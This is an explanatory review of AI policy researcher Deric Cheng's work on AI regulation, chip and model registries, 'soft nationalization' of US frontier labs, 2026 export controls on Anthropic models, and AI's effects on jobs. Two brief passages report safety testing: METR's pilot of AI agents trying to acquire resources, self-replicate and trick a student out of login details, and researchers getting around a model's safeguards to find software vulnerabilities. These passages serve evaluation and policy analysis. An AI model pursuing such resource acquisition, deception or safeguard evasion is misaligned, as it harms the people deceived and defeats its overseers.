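# Deric Cheng on AI governance scenarios and the economy after AGI

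## Who Deric Cheng is and what he wrote on AI regulation

Deric Cheng is an AI policy researcher who previously worked in software engineering. He is Director of Research at the Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with how everyone might share in the economic gains from advanced AI, and he leads the AGI Social Contract, a consortium of experts who propose economic policies to that end. For most of 2024 he wrote about how governments regulate AI. Since then he has written mostly about how AI may affect jobs and incomes.

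By Cheng's own account, he worked at Google's Interaction Lab from 2015 to 2018, building prototypes for a successor to the Google Glass headset. He later became the fifth software engineer at Alchemy, a start-up that supplies infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain. He then led governance research at Convergence Analysis, a think tank that Kristoffersson and Cheng introduced in *Announcing Convergence Analysis* (2024). It grew out of a research collaboration on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* lists a staff of nine, a budget of $950,000, and funding from individual philanthropists and grantmakers concerned about existential risk. That background helps explain why Cheng's early reports tend to treat more government visibility into AI development as a good thing and focus on how to achieve it.

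AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or exceed people at nearly all cognitive work. Transformative AI is a looser term in most writing, but Cheng's later article on jobs defines it strictly as AI that outperforms people in all cognitive and physical labor, though not necessarily more cheaply. A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

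Convergence Analysis favors scenario planning, which means working out consequences and responses for several possible futures without first settling how likely each one is. Suppose a finance ministry worries that AI will take over most office work by 2035. A forecaster might put the chance at 20 percent, and the ministry might not know what to do with that number. A scenario planner would describe one world where it happens and one where it doesn't, trace how each affects income tax receipts, and look for measures that would help in both. But without some sense of the odds, the ministry can't tell how much to spend on preparing for either world. Convergence presents the method as a complement to forecasting. Choosing which scenarios to study also involves judging how likely they are. Kristoffersson and Cheng said the team would begin with futures in which transformative AI arrives in under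 15 years, which makes sense only if such futures are likely enough to be worth studying.

### The 2024 review of AI regulation

The governance program started from the complaint that dozens of people were calling for AI policies, but hardly anyone had checked whether a given policy was feasible, would work, or would do damage elsewhere. Before assessing individual proposals, Cheng and his colleague Elliot McKernon, a science writer with a doctorate in mathematics, set out to describe existing law. They published the results as a series of about ten forum posts, each on one subject, starting in March 2024. *AI Model Registries* (2024) was the third. In May they gathered the series into a single report, *2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape*, which compares the United States, the European Union and China on safety evaluations, model registries, incident reporting, open-source models,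 cybersecurity, discrimination, disclosures, and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards.

Most of the analysis is in the opening chapter, on structure. A government has to decide whether to classify AI systems by their use, by the computing power used to train them, by the risk they pose, or, as China does, as one kind of algorithm among others. It also has to choose the point of regulation, Cheng and McKernon's term for the place in the supply chain where the rules apply. The two decisions depend on each other. American companies held about 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips, so the US could regulate chips and the firms that sell them. The EU cared most about the rights of people affected by AI, so it put its duties on the organizations that publish models for commercial use.

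China had taken what the report calls a vertical approach, regulating each technology separately. It issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on synthetic media such as deepfakes in 2022, and on generative AI in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The wording was broad, with one article requiring providers to generate content that is "positive, healthy, and uplifting", which leaves the Cyberspace Administration of China to decide what counts. Cheng and McKernon concluded that China's priority was social control. They expected a comprehensive AI law to absorb the separate regulations, as a general cybersecurity law had done for internet regulations in 2017.

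The EU had taken the opposite approach with its AI Act, a single "horizontal" law for all uses of AI, with four levels of risk and a central AI Office to oversee it. The Act bans uses at the top level and places heavy duties on high-risk ones, such as hiring or education. Fines run from 1.5 to 7 percent of a firm's worldwide sales. In the US, a gridlocked Congress had left AI regulation to the White House, which mostly told individual agencies to write reports and standards. The report describes the controls on chip exports to China as the only binding American action, and it explains American policy as a whole in terms of the rivalry with China.

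Model registries show how much these aims differ. A model registry is a government database in which developers must enter their AI systems, and by 2024 all three governments had one in some form. China required developers of algorithms that can shape public opinion to file within ten days of launch, with a security self-assessment. The EU wanted entries only for high-risk uses, and its database seemed to Cheng and McKernon little more than a contact directory. In the US, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever its use. The reports had to cover the model's security and the results of tests in which people try to provoke dangerous behavior. GPT-4, then among the best models, had probably taken about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The order covered no existing model, and Cheng and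 McKernon took this as a sign that the administration did not want to slow its own labs.

Safety evaluations were in a worse state. The report describes a pilot by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that used twelve tasks to test whether four AI agents could acquire resources and copy themselves. All four found a password stored in a file system. None tricked a university student into giving up login details, and one researched the wrong person of the same name. METR's researchers judged the agents far from dangerous but conceded that the tests were not robust and that slightly better agents might do much better. Cheng and McKernon concluded that a government can't require a lab to pass a test that nobody has built. The EU required assessments for high-risk systems and China required security self-assessments whose contents were not public, but neither requirement was based on tests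 designed for advanced AI. Cheng and McKernon thought regulators lacked the staff and expertise to build such tests and labs had a conflict of interest, so independent evaluators would have to grow within five years.

China and the EU differed over which incidents to report and how fast. Chinese draft rules from December 2023 gave operators one hour to report serious cybersecurity incidents, such as one that disrupts water or power for more than 100,000 people. The rules did not mention AI, but they would cover an AI failure with the same effects. The EU Act required AI developers to track "serious incidents", which include deaths and breaches of fundamental rights.

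The report describes AI regulation as of May 2024, and Convergence Analysis warned at the time that it would go out of date. The American chapters are the most outdated. Cheng and McKernon had pointed out that a new president can easily undo an executive order, and President Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025, which ended the 10^26 reporting requirement. The export controls have loosened too. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a January 2026 policy that lets Nvidia sell China up to half as many H200 chips as it has sold in the US. The authors expected China's comprehensive law in late 2024, but it did not appear then. The report contrasts American rules based on computing power with European rules based on use, but the difference is less sharp than this, because the final AI Act also has a computing threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose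 model above 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Parts of the report still describe the Act as a draft and cite article numbers from earlier versions. The account of how to classify AI and where to regulate it has lasted better, since it doesn't depend on any one statute.

### Registering AI chips

The first single proposal Cheng examined in depth was a chip registry, in *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (2024), published that April. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of advanced chips, and very few companies sell them, so a government that knows where the chips are knows roughly who can train such models. Two months earlier, The Next Web (2024) had already covered a proposal for an international registry in which every chip carries a unique identifier and every seller reports every transfer. Cheng asked whether the US could set up a registry, and assessed the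 policy's feasibility, effectiveness and externalities, meaning side effects on innovation and competition.

The two halves of the policy differ in feasibility. In the first half, manufacturers register the chips they make. Cheng found this easy because Nvidia and AMD had over 95 percent of the market between them. Dozens of other organizations design AI chips, but most of them keep the chips in their own data centers and rent out computing time, so they have no sales to record. The government would need the cooperation of two or three American companies. The president could start the process with an executive order to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. The obstacle was that BIS was badly underfunded, and only Congress could give it more money.

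The second half, in which owners report each time a chip changes hands, is harder to enforce abroad. American law already requires American companies to report transfers of certain military goods, but it had no precedent for requiring, say, a data center firm in Malaysia to report a sale to a buyer in Indonesia. The nearest tool is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the US extends its export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Cheng thought the government could expand that rule to cover transfers between foreign companies and stop American supplies, including future chips, from going to companies that refused to comply. He called this a "drastic expansion" and expected allies to object to the surveillance. He also considered security features built into the chips, but thought they would be hard to implement and could probably be bypassed. He did not expect the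 executive branch to require them.

The report predicts that a registry would immediately reduce smuggling, show more clearly who holds how much computing power, and provide a foundation for later rules, such as limits on the computing power available to an organization. But this prediction is about a registry that the US enforces globally, the version that looked so difficult in the feasibility test. The easy version stops at the first sale, and much of the smuggling seems to happen after that, so the feasible policy is not quite the one predicted to be effective. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) mentions allegations that traders use Malaysia and Singapore as grey markets for China.

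The externalities test has a similar problem. Cheng concluded that a registry would do little harm to innovation because it restricts nothing by itself, but he acknowledged that it would make later restrictions easier to impose. If those restrictions are counted among the registry's benefits, their costs should be counted too.

Convergence Analysis says the report led to a joint proposal for a chip registry with researchers from three other think tanks, RAND, CNAS and IAPS. By its account, the proposal reached the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2024 through Michael McCaul, then the committee's chairman, and was "ultimately tabled" (set aside, in American usage). Cheng's report came out that same month, so the collaboration either moved very quickly or had begun before the report was published.

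Congress returned to the problem a year later with a different approach. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which the Washington think tank CSIS describes in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence that a chip had been diverted. As introduced, it would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end-user, similar to the registry Cheng had studied. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0, according to the website Legis1. The bill as introduced gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the main requirement. The committee's March 2026 version, which Rehman quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives it a year and allows periodic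 physical audits as an alternative to software or hardware tracking. Rehman objects that audits have to be random or at short notice, since a smuggler who knows the date can move the evidence first.

The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defense authorization act, which Congress nearly always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, an article Senator Banks's office posted in July 2026, reported that the Senate version would include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). In mid-November, negotiators were still working on the chip provisions, and Rehman expected a final text in December.

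Cheng's political forecasts have been mixed. He thought the executive branch would probably want a registry and that Congress was too gridlocked to pass one. Since then, the White House has relaxed controls, while members of both parties in Congress have pushed to tighten them. He was right that Congress would not pass a registry soon, but the Chip Security Act centers on the part he thought least likely, security mechanisms for the chips themselves.

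His technical doubts are harder to assess. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that a method of verifying location from signal delays has been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. If his account is accurate, "difficult to implement" was too pessimistic. The H100 demonstration involved cooperative owners, so it doesn't show whether a determined smuggler could defeat the check.

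One objection to the whole approach is Chatham House's argument that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because developers now get much of their progress from better algorithms and more efficient models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did under export controls. This weakens the case for using a registry to hold China back more than the case for using one to gather information. In the same article, Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing resources and recommends limits on computing power as one layer among several.

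### Registering AI models

While writing the regulatory review, Convergence's researchers decided that model registries deserved more study than they had received. This led to McKernon, Glasser and colleagues' *AI Model Registries* (2024), published that October, with Cheng as the third of four authors. The fourth, Gillian Hadfield, had argued for a national registry before Cheng or Convergence did, in Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly's *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). Cuéllar and O'Reilly also collaborated on the new report.

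In the report, McKernon and colleagues ask national governments to make developers register frontier models before releasing them to the public. A developer would state the model's size, general architecture and security measures, the computing power and data used to build it, and any test results, and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues compare this with what American and European regulators already require of makers of drugs, chemicals and nuclear devices. Governments would enforce registration by fining developers a percentage of their annual turnover and by requiring businesses that use frontier models to check that the models are registered. The requirement on businesses is the cleverer measure, because an unregistered model would lose its customers.

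The authors leave out licenses and mandatory safety standards to keep the burden on developers low. A regulator could therefore see in the registry that a model had done alarmingly well on a test of bioweapons knowledge and have no power under the registry to stop its release. The authors see registration as groundwork for later regulation, and Cheng and McKernon's May report had listed what might follow, up to disabling risky models.

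Convergence Analysis says that the registry report shaped American rules through formal consultation with BIS, that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes specific language from it, and that the consultation report for the Paris AI summit cites it many times. The American claim should be discounted somewhat, because BIS published its proposed rule on reporting by AI developers in September 2024, a month before the registry report came out. Any effect on that text must have come through earlier conversations. The rule was also meant to carry out the Biden order that Trump revoked in January 2025. The European claim matters more if it is true, because the code accompanies a law that is still in force, but Convergence does not say which passages it means.

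## Soft nationalization: a model of US government control over AI labs

In his work on registries, Cheng asked what governments should require of AI developers. In August 2024, he and Corin Katzke, a colleague at Convergence Analysis, asked what the US government was likely to do to those developers. Their answer was soft nationalization, which they defined both as a set of tools and as a process. The tools are policy levers that give a government more control over "the direction, impact, and applications of a private industry or organization". A policy lever is a measure a government can use to influence a lab, from a reporting rule to the purchase of its shares. The process is "progressively increasing government control over frontier AI labs via iterative policy levers".

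In total nationalization, the traditional kind, the state takes full ownership and control of a company. At the other end, ordinary regulation limits what a company may do but leaves its goals and management to its owners, as with a bank or a drug maker. Cheng and Katzke expected the line between regulation and nationalization to blur. For example, shareholders would still own a lab that had a government official on its board and an obligation to build weapons, but few people would call that lab merely regulated.

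Cheng and Katzke were replying to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who had predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that Washington would soon gather frontier AI research into a "Manhattan Project for AI". They called such predictions "reductive and misleading" and expected many partial measures spread over years. They acknowledged in a footnote that Aschenbrenner had allowed for defense contracts and voluntary agreements in place of seizure, so the disagreement is narrowly about whether the research ends up in one centralized project led by the government.

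Cheng and Katzke presented this as a description and said they were not recommending any of the levers or a national security approach to AI in general. They thought AI safety groups were planning without a realistic picture of the government's role.

### Why control would grow

In 2024 Cheng and Katzke argued that private American companies would be among the first to build AI with transformative capabilities. They cited one estimate that Chinese models were 18 months behind and another that Chinese chip development was five to ten years behind. They also argued that such AI matters for national security because it could run autonomous weapons, make cyberattacks cheaper and more effective, and might act in ways its operators did not expect. Finally, they noted that the US has for decades put its military and technological superiority first and treated any challenge to it as a threat. They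 concluded that the government would take more control over the labs wherever national security was at stake, as it had begun to do with chips through the 2022 export controls.

These premises better explain why the government would care about the labs than why it would control them. A president who puts superiority first might decide that the fastest way to keep it is to leave the labs alone. The Trump administration came into office promising roughly that, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. To conclude that the government would take control, one also has to assume, as seems likely, that the labs will eventually do something, or fail to do something, that the government can't accept.

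### Why full ownership is unlikely

Cheng and Katzke gave three reasons why the government would stop short of full ownership. One was that American policymakers would expect it to endanger the country's lead by removing the competition and incentives behind it. But policymakers' beliefs can change in an emergency. A forum reader, Akash, argued that if Washington became very worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, it would find a way around the economic and legal problems. Cheng and Katzke replied that politicians might take three to five years to become that worried and would try weaker measures in the meantime. Resistance to state ownership has also softened since 2024. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, notes that President Trump has already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, though these fall far short of a takeover.

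Their second reason was that nationalization would be expensive and would meet legal and political resistance. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI labs were closely integrated with the rest of their business. The point is strong for Google but weaker for OpenAI or Anthropic, which a government could take over without acquiring unrelated businesses such as a search engine. Cheng and Katzke conceded that nationalizing only the labs was more plausible. The price could still deter a government, since OpenAI alone was valued at $850 billion by June 2026. Cheng and Katzke also included the $3 trillion value of the chip company Nvidia, but a government could own the labs without owning their chip supplier.

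The last reason is the strongest. The government can probably get what it wants without owning the labs. It wants to keep dangerous capabilities away from China and to use them itself, and it has little interest in running a consumer chatbot. What happened in June 2026 supports this, since a single order took two leading models off the market without the government owning a share. But this approach works best when the government wants to prevent something or buy something. If it wanted to decide what the labs research, it would need to combine several of the strongest levers, and the result would hardly differ from ownership.

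### The thirteen sets of levers

Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen sets of levers in four groups, each running from mild to strong.

| Group | Set | Mildest step | Strongest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Oversight | Monitoring of key data | Permanent officials inside the lab |
| Management | Management | Government advisers | Government choice of executives |
| Management | Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merger of labs into a federal agency |
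| Operations | Development | Reports on large training runs | Ban on research above a threshold |
| Operations | Customers | Disclosure of major customers | Federal agency as sole distributor |
| Operations | Uses | Reports on uses and misuse | Federal agency decides every use |
| Operations | Computing power | Reports on chips and data centers | Government ownership of major data centers |
| Security | Personnel | Security clearances | Compulsory government employment |
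| Security | Research | Classification of some research | Government ownership of inventions |
| Security | Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Outside security audits |
| Security | Containment | Isolated test environments | Federal power to shut a system down |
| Finance | Shares | Stake of 10 to 25 percent | Full purchase |
| Finance | Profits and taxes | Limits on moving profits abroad | Caps on investors' returns |

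Under the set of controls on customers, for example, a lab would at first only have to tell federal agencies who its major customers are and how they use its models. It might then have to verify customers' identities, as banks do. After that, the government could require labs to get significant contracts approved in advance, as it does for arms exports, or ban whole categories of foreign customers. In the most extreme case, a federal agency would become the only distributor and decide who gets access.

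"Soft Nationalization" predicts that the government will combine levers in response to events, and it illustrates this with three scenarios without claiming that any of them is likely. The second is an arms race. In late 2029, US intelligence learns that China has developed swarms of autonomous combat drones that can get through American and Taiwanese air defenses. The US has fallen behind because it funded exploratory research and left the labs to themselves, while China tied its labs to its defense industry. After the news leaks and alarms the public, Washington requires the labs to put substantial resources into a military development partnership, demands security clearances for key researchers, and restricts the sharing of research with countries outside its alliances. It also puts its own representatives on the labs' boards and introduces permits for owning or using the most advanced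 chips, because export controls have not stopped smuggling.

That package draws on five of the thirteen sets and none of the financial ones. It illustrates the paper's main claim well, because it gives the government substantial influence over the labs' work while their shareholders keep their shares. But the government may not need the whole package. The partnership and the clearances address the drone problem directly, whereas a board seat would matter mainly if a lab were slow to cooperate.

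In the milder "brain drain" scenario, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of top researchers in 2027, and the US responds by limiting where key researchers may work and travel, placing officials inside the labs, and funding joint research. In the most extreme scenario, set in 2035, a biotech start-up's AI makes it easy to design bioweapons, and the government buys the company outright and bans similar private research.

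### What the model rules out

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the term covers too much, because contracts and some forms of oversight aren't nationalization of any kind, and most American industries are heavily regulated without anyone calling them softly nationalized. The reader added that the name might put off people who would accept the same monitoring under a plainer name. Cheng agreed that the term wasn't the best one for many of the individual levers and said that he and Katzke had been trying to find one label for the whole spectrum of government involvement.

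If soft nationalization is defined as a set of tools ranging from a one-off contract to a full purchase, almost anything the government does will count as an example. Defined as a process, it is a testable prediction. It would be wrong if federal control stayed flat while AI became more dangerous, or if the government went from light regulation to owning the whole industry within a few months. Cheng and Katzke also said that total nationalization would come only as a last resort, so a takeover before weaker tools had been tried would count against their model too.

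They promised a longer report within the next quarter on the legal feasibility, side effects and likely use of each lever, but it does not seem to have appeared. This matters because the article mostly lists what the government could do, and the report was meant to cover which levers the government would probably choose.

### Advice for a Republican administration

*Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, which Cheng wrote after Trump's election in November 2024, draws practical advice from the model. Cheng expected national security, followed by economic interests, to dominate AI regulation for the next four years. He advised safety groups to look for projects that also serve these interests, such as tracking chips to reduce smuggling or improving the labs' cybersecurity, and at least to avoid proposals that openly conflict with them. He thought treaties devoted purely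 to AI safety were unlikely to succeed, since Trump disliked multilateral agreements and such treaties would burden American companies most. He suggested that the Defense Department, which has far more money than the Commerce Department, might eventually become a key ally.

This is sensible advice for a group that wants to get a bill passed soon, but it is riskier for a whole movement because it sets aside measures meant to stop countries from racing each other. If every safety group followed it, nobody would be preparing an agreement for when a crisis made one possible. Cheng acknowledged that certain events could quickly change what was politically viable.

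### The test of 2026

Federal control over the labs shrank in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement. It grew again in 2026, starting with a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts that Anthropic was willing to support lawful national security work but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would not accept such limits and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can bar a supplier from military contracts.

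According to the Cairo Review, the conflict is over whether the lab or the state sets the limits on military use. None of the thirteen sets really covers this. The nearest is government contracts, but Cheng and Katzke treated contracts as a way to draw labs closer to the government, and here the government pushed a lab away. They also imagined the government restricting how people use AI, whereas the Pentagon was objecting to restrictions set by the lab. The dispute also makes the Defense Department look less likely to be the ally of AI safety that Cheng hoped for.

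The next step, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), looked much milder. This executive order of June 2 told agencies to design a voluntary framework for access to new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. Cheng and Katzke's oversight set includes early access, although they described it as something the government might require. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

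Commentators disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary preapproval system in practice. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* gives the ban on licensing more weight but points out that a mandatory system would need the same kind of government test of dangerous capabilities. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August and declined to publish it, so outsiders can't check its terms.

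On June 12, before the framework existed, the government went much further by imposing export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It ordered the company to deny access to foreign nationals, including those living in the US. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30. General access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, while Mythos 5 went back to a restricted group of organizations. The order was almost exactly the lever that bars categories of foreign customers, but in effect it temporarily banned both models.

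The government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so most of what is known about its reasons comes from Anthropic. Anthropic says Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. It says it then tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the order denied foreign attackers little that they didn't already have. The government may have known more than it disclosed, but according to the Cairo Review, secret evidence of Chinese access to Mythos is unlikely to have been the main reason for the order.

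The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing, partly as an extension of existing work. A lever on customers thus led to more oversight, an interaction that Cheng and Katzke's separate lists don't cover.

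The government apparently didn't need a formal order to restrict access to GPT-5.6. According to the risk analysis firm Stratfor, OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer the models only to a few organizations vetted by the government. This matches the lever of government approval for customers. OpenAI went along but said such a process should not become the long-term default. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" and the administration's actions an overreaction. In November 2024 Cheng thought limits on uses and customers might take longer than four years, but the first major ones came about 17 months into Trump's term.

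These cases support Cheng and Katzke on the direction of policy. They fit less well with the idea that the government escalates from mild levers to strong ones, since the administration imposed a drastic restriction within days of announcing a voluntary framework and withdrew it 18 days later. In 2024, a forum reader had wondered whether the government could use informal, unannounced means to gain as much control as nationalization would give it. That possibility deserved more attention than the article gave it, because nearly all the levers it discusses are formal measures with a legal precedent. The Cairo Review now expects soft nationalization to advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation.

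The government does not appear to have used any of the ownership levers on a frontier lab. In June, Trump raised the idea of public stakes in AI companies, but Stan found no legal mechanism for it. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea of giving US sovereign funds a 5 percent stake in each leading AI company. That is half the smallest stake Cheng and Katzke considered. Their article was mostly about control, whereas the main purpose of these proposals seems to be sharing AI's profits with the public.

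Cheng and Katzke also claimed that the US would not choose to slow frontier AI development without an international agreement that included rivals such as China. Stratfor judged that the restrictions of June 2026 threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, which seems to count against this claim. But the restrictions applied to releasing models, and neither company is known to have been forced to stop training them. The administration also presented the Fable 5 controls as temporary. InfoQ (2026) quotes the White House AI adviser David Sacks as saying that it wanted the model back in general release "as soon as possible". So the restrictions don't refute the claim, though limits on release may eventually slow development too. Labs pay for research partly with the income from released models, and a government that can delay a release for three weeks could delay one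 for a year. The clearest evidence against the claim would be a government refusal to let a lab begin a large training run, and no such refusal is publicly known.

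## What advanced AI does to jobs: Threshold 2030 and Cheng's own scenario

Cheng's turn from regulation to jobs began with Threshold 2030, a conference in Boston on October 30 and 31, 2024, about the effects AI might have on the economy by 2030. Convergence Analysis hosted it with Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, gave $77,000. In *Conference Report*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2025) reported 30 participants, from organizations including OpenAI, DeepMind, the OECD, MIT and the UN. Convergence Analysis reported 25 in its review of the year, perhaps because it left out the hosts' own staff. The group was small and invited, so its views can't be taken to represent those of economists in general.

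The participants worked with three scenarios for 2030. In the weakest, AI systems are better versions of the chatbots of 2024 and still act only when people direct them. In the middle one, they outperform people at 95 percent of well-defined tasks but are worse at combining tasks and dealing with colleagues, so they need oversight. In the strongest, they outperform people at all cognitive work and could do nearly any job. The organizers asked everyone to set aside their own views on how fast AI would advance, as is usual in scenario planning.

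On the first day, participants wrote more than 100 pages describing life in these worlds. On the second, five groups diagrammed what drives productivity, inequality, quality of life, the economies of developing countries, and diffusion, the spread of a technology from its developers into ordinary use. The diffusion group thought the share of cognitive work that AI takes over by 2030 would depend on access to the best models, regulation, how easily firms can fit AI into their work, and its cost relative to human staff. Participants also made forecasts on both days. Cheng's present employer still uses this general method. In July 2026, it and Partnership on AI brought 46 leaders to Washington to plan for two very different AI futures, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*.

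### Forty percent unemployment, or seven

In the written exercises, unemployment reached as much as 40 percent in the strongest scenario. The same group made much milder forecasts for 2030, expecting 9 percent fewer programmers, 6 percent more physicians, a "moderate (2%) increase" in global unemployment, and a stable labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital.

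These results don't necessarily conflict, because participants based their forecasts on their own expectations, not on the scenarios. Someone can think the strongest scenario would be disastrous for employment but is unlikely by 2030. Suppose unemployment would be 40 percent in that scenario and about 5 percent otherwise. A 6 percent chance of the scenario would then raise the expected rate by about two points. A median forecast might rise less, since unlikely extremes barely affect medians.

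Cheng and colleagues don't specify whether "2%" means percentage points, but it almost certainly does. People forecast the unemployment rate itself on the public version of the question, Metaculus' *What will the total world unemployment rate be in 2030?* (2024), where a later estimate was 6.44 percent. The International Labour Organization expects a rate of about 4.9 percent for 2026, according to Macao News' *Global employment outlook marred by stalled progress and looming risks*. A rise of two points would take that to about 7 percent, but a rise of two percent would take it only to 5.0, a change so small that hardly anyone would call it moderate. The figure for programmers is also very uncertain. In early 2025 the combined forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the global number of full time programmers working* (2024) had a median of 91.5 percent of the 2024 number, but its middle half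 ran from 57 to 122 percent.

A fairer comparison would ask people to assume a scenario and then forecast. Karger and Kuusela (2026) led such a survey of 69 leading economists, among others, between October 2025 and February 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute summarizes in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all software engineers and runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. This is at least as extreme as the strongest scenario in Boston, which covered only cognitive work. Assuming this scenario, the economists still forecast unemployment of only 6 percent, and they expected labor force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work, to fall from 62.6 percent to 59.1 percent in 2030.

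So the difference in assumptions explains only part of the gap. The 40 percent figure was also the top of a range in a creative exercise, and most economists would probably reject it even if they accepted the scenario. Their main reason is that new technology spreads slowly. Electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and power plants and data centers take years to build. This is a good reason to expect little change by 2030, but a weaker one to expect, as these economists also did, that 55 percent of adults would still be in the labor force in 2050, twenty years after robots had overtaken people at nearly all industrial work.

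The Boston participants debated labor share, and most came to expect little change by 2030. Those who expected a fall argued that AI was beginning to replace workers it had once assisted, for example in call centers. Skeptics replied that labor share had stayed flat through earlier upheavals such as the internet. This is only roughly true of the US, where *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the decline at slightly more than four percentage points over the four decades after 1980.

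Another of the conference's questions, Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* (2024), had a median forecast of 14 percent for 2030. If that many workers lose their jobs to AI and unemployment still stays below 7 percent, most of them must find other work or stop looking for it.

### Jobs that resist automation

In March 2025 Cheng published an informal taxonomy of the work that might remain in a rich economy, such as the US, where transformative AI is already widespread. He left out jobs that survive only because they pay very little.

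| Category | Examples | What protects the jobs | How long Cheng expects it to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent communicators | Software developers, project managers | Dealing with clients and colleagues in person | Until people are comfortable instructing AI directly |
| Interpersonal specialists | Therapists, nannies, sports coaches | Human contact | Very long in person; online, only for the best |
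| Decision arbiters | Judges, legislators, military commanders | Distrust of AI, and the law | Permanently in some roles; slow erosion in others |
| Authentic creatives | Memoirists, singers, actors | Audiences who care that a person made the work | Indefinitely, where audiences do care |
| Low-volume artisans | Violin makers, restorers | Markets too small to repay the cost of special robots | Until robots get cheaper, or longer for handmade goods |
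| Manual dexterity specialists | Plumbers, firefighters, surgeons | The cost of versatile robots | Possibly decades |

A plumber's job is safe only while a robot costs more than a plumber, but a judge's job can be safe for as long as voters want human judges, however good the software gets. Cheng expects AI to overtake people at cognitive work first and robots to become cheaper than unskilled workers later, perhaps decades later. A gap that long would make manual work much safer than office work for most of a current worker's career.

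The intent communicators fit the taxonomy least well. Cheng's example is a programmer who no longer writes code but meets the chief executive, interviews customers and tells the AI what to build. Cheng supposes that the AI may be unable to do these things itself, but he also assumes that AI outperforms people at all cognitive work, which includes finding out what a customer wants. Only some customers' preference for talking to a person protects this programmer, and Cheng expects that preference to fade.

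He estimates that an AI-run system, such as a company's programming division, might need 40 to 80 percent fewer people, and that there might be many more such systems because they would be cheaper. A division of ten programmers would shrink to between two and six. For total employment to stay the same, the number of divisions would have to grow to between 1.7 and 5 times the current number. If firms pass their savings on to customers, this would require customers to spend at least as much in total on programmers' work as before.

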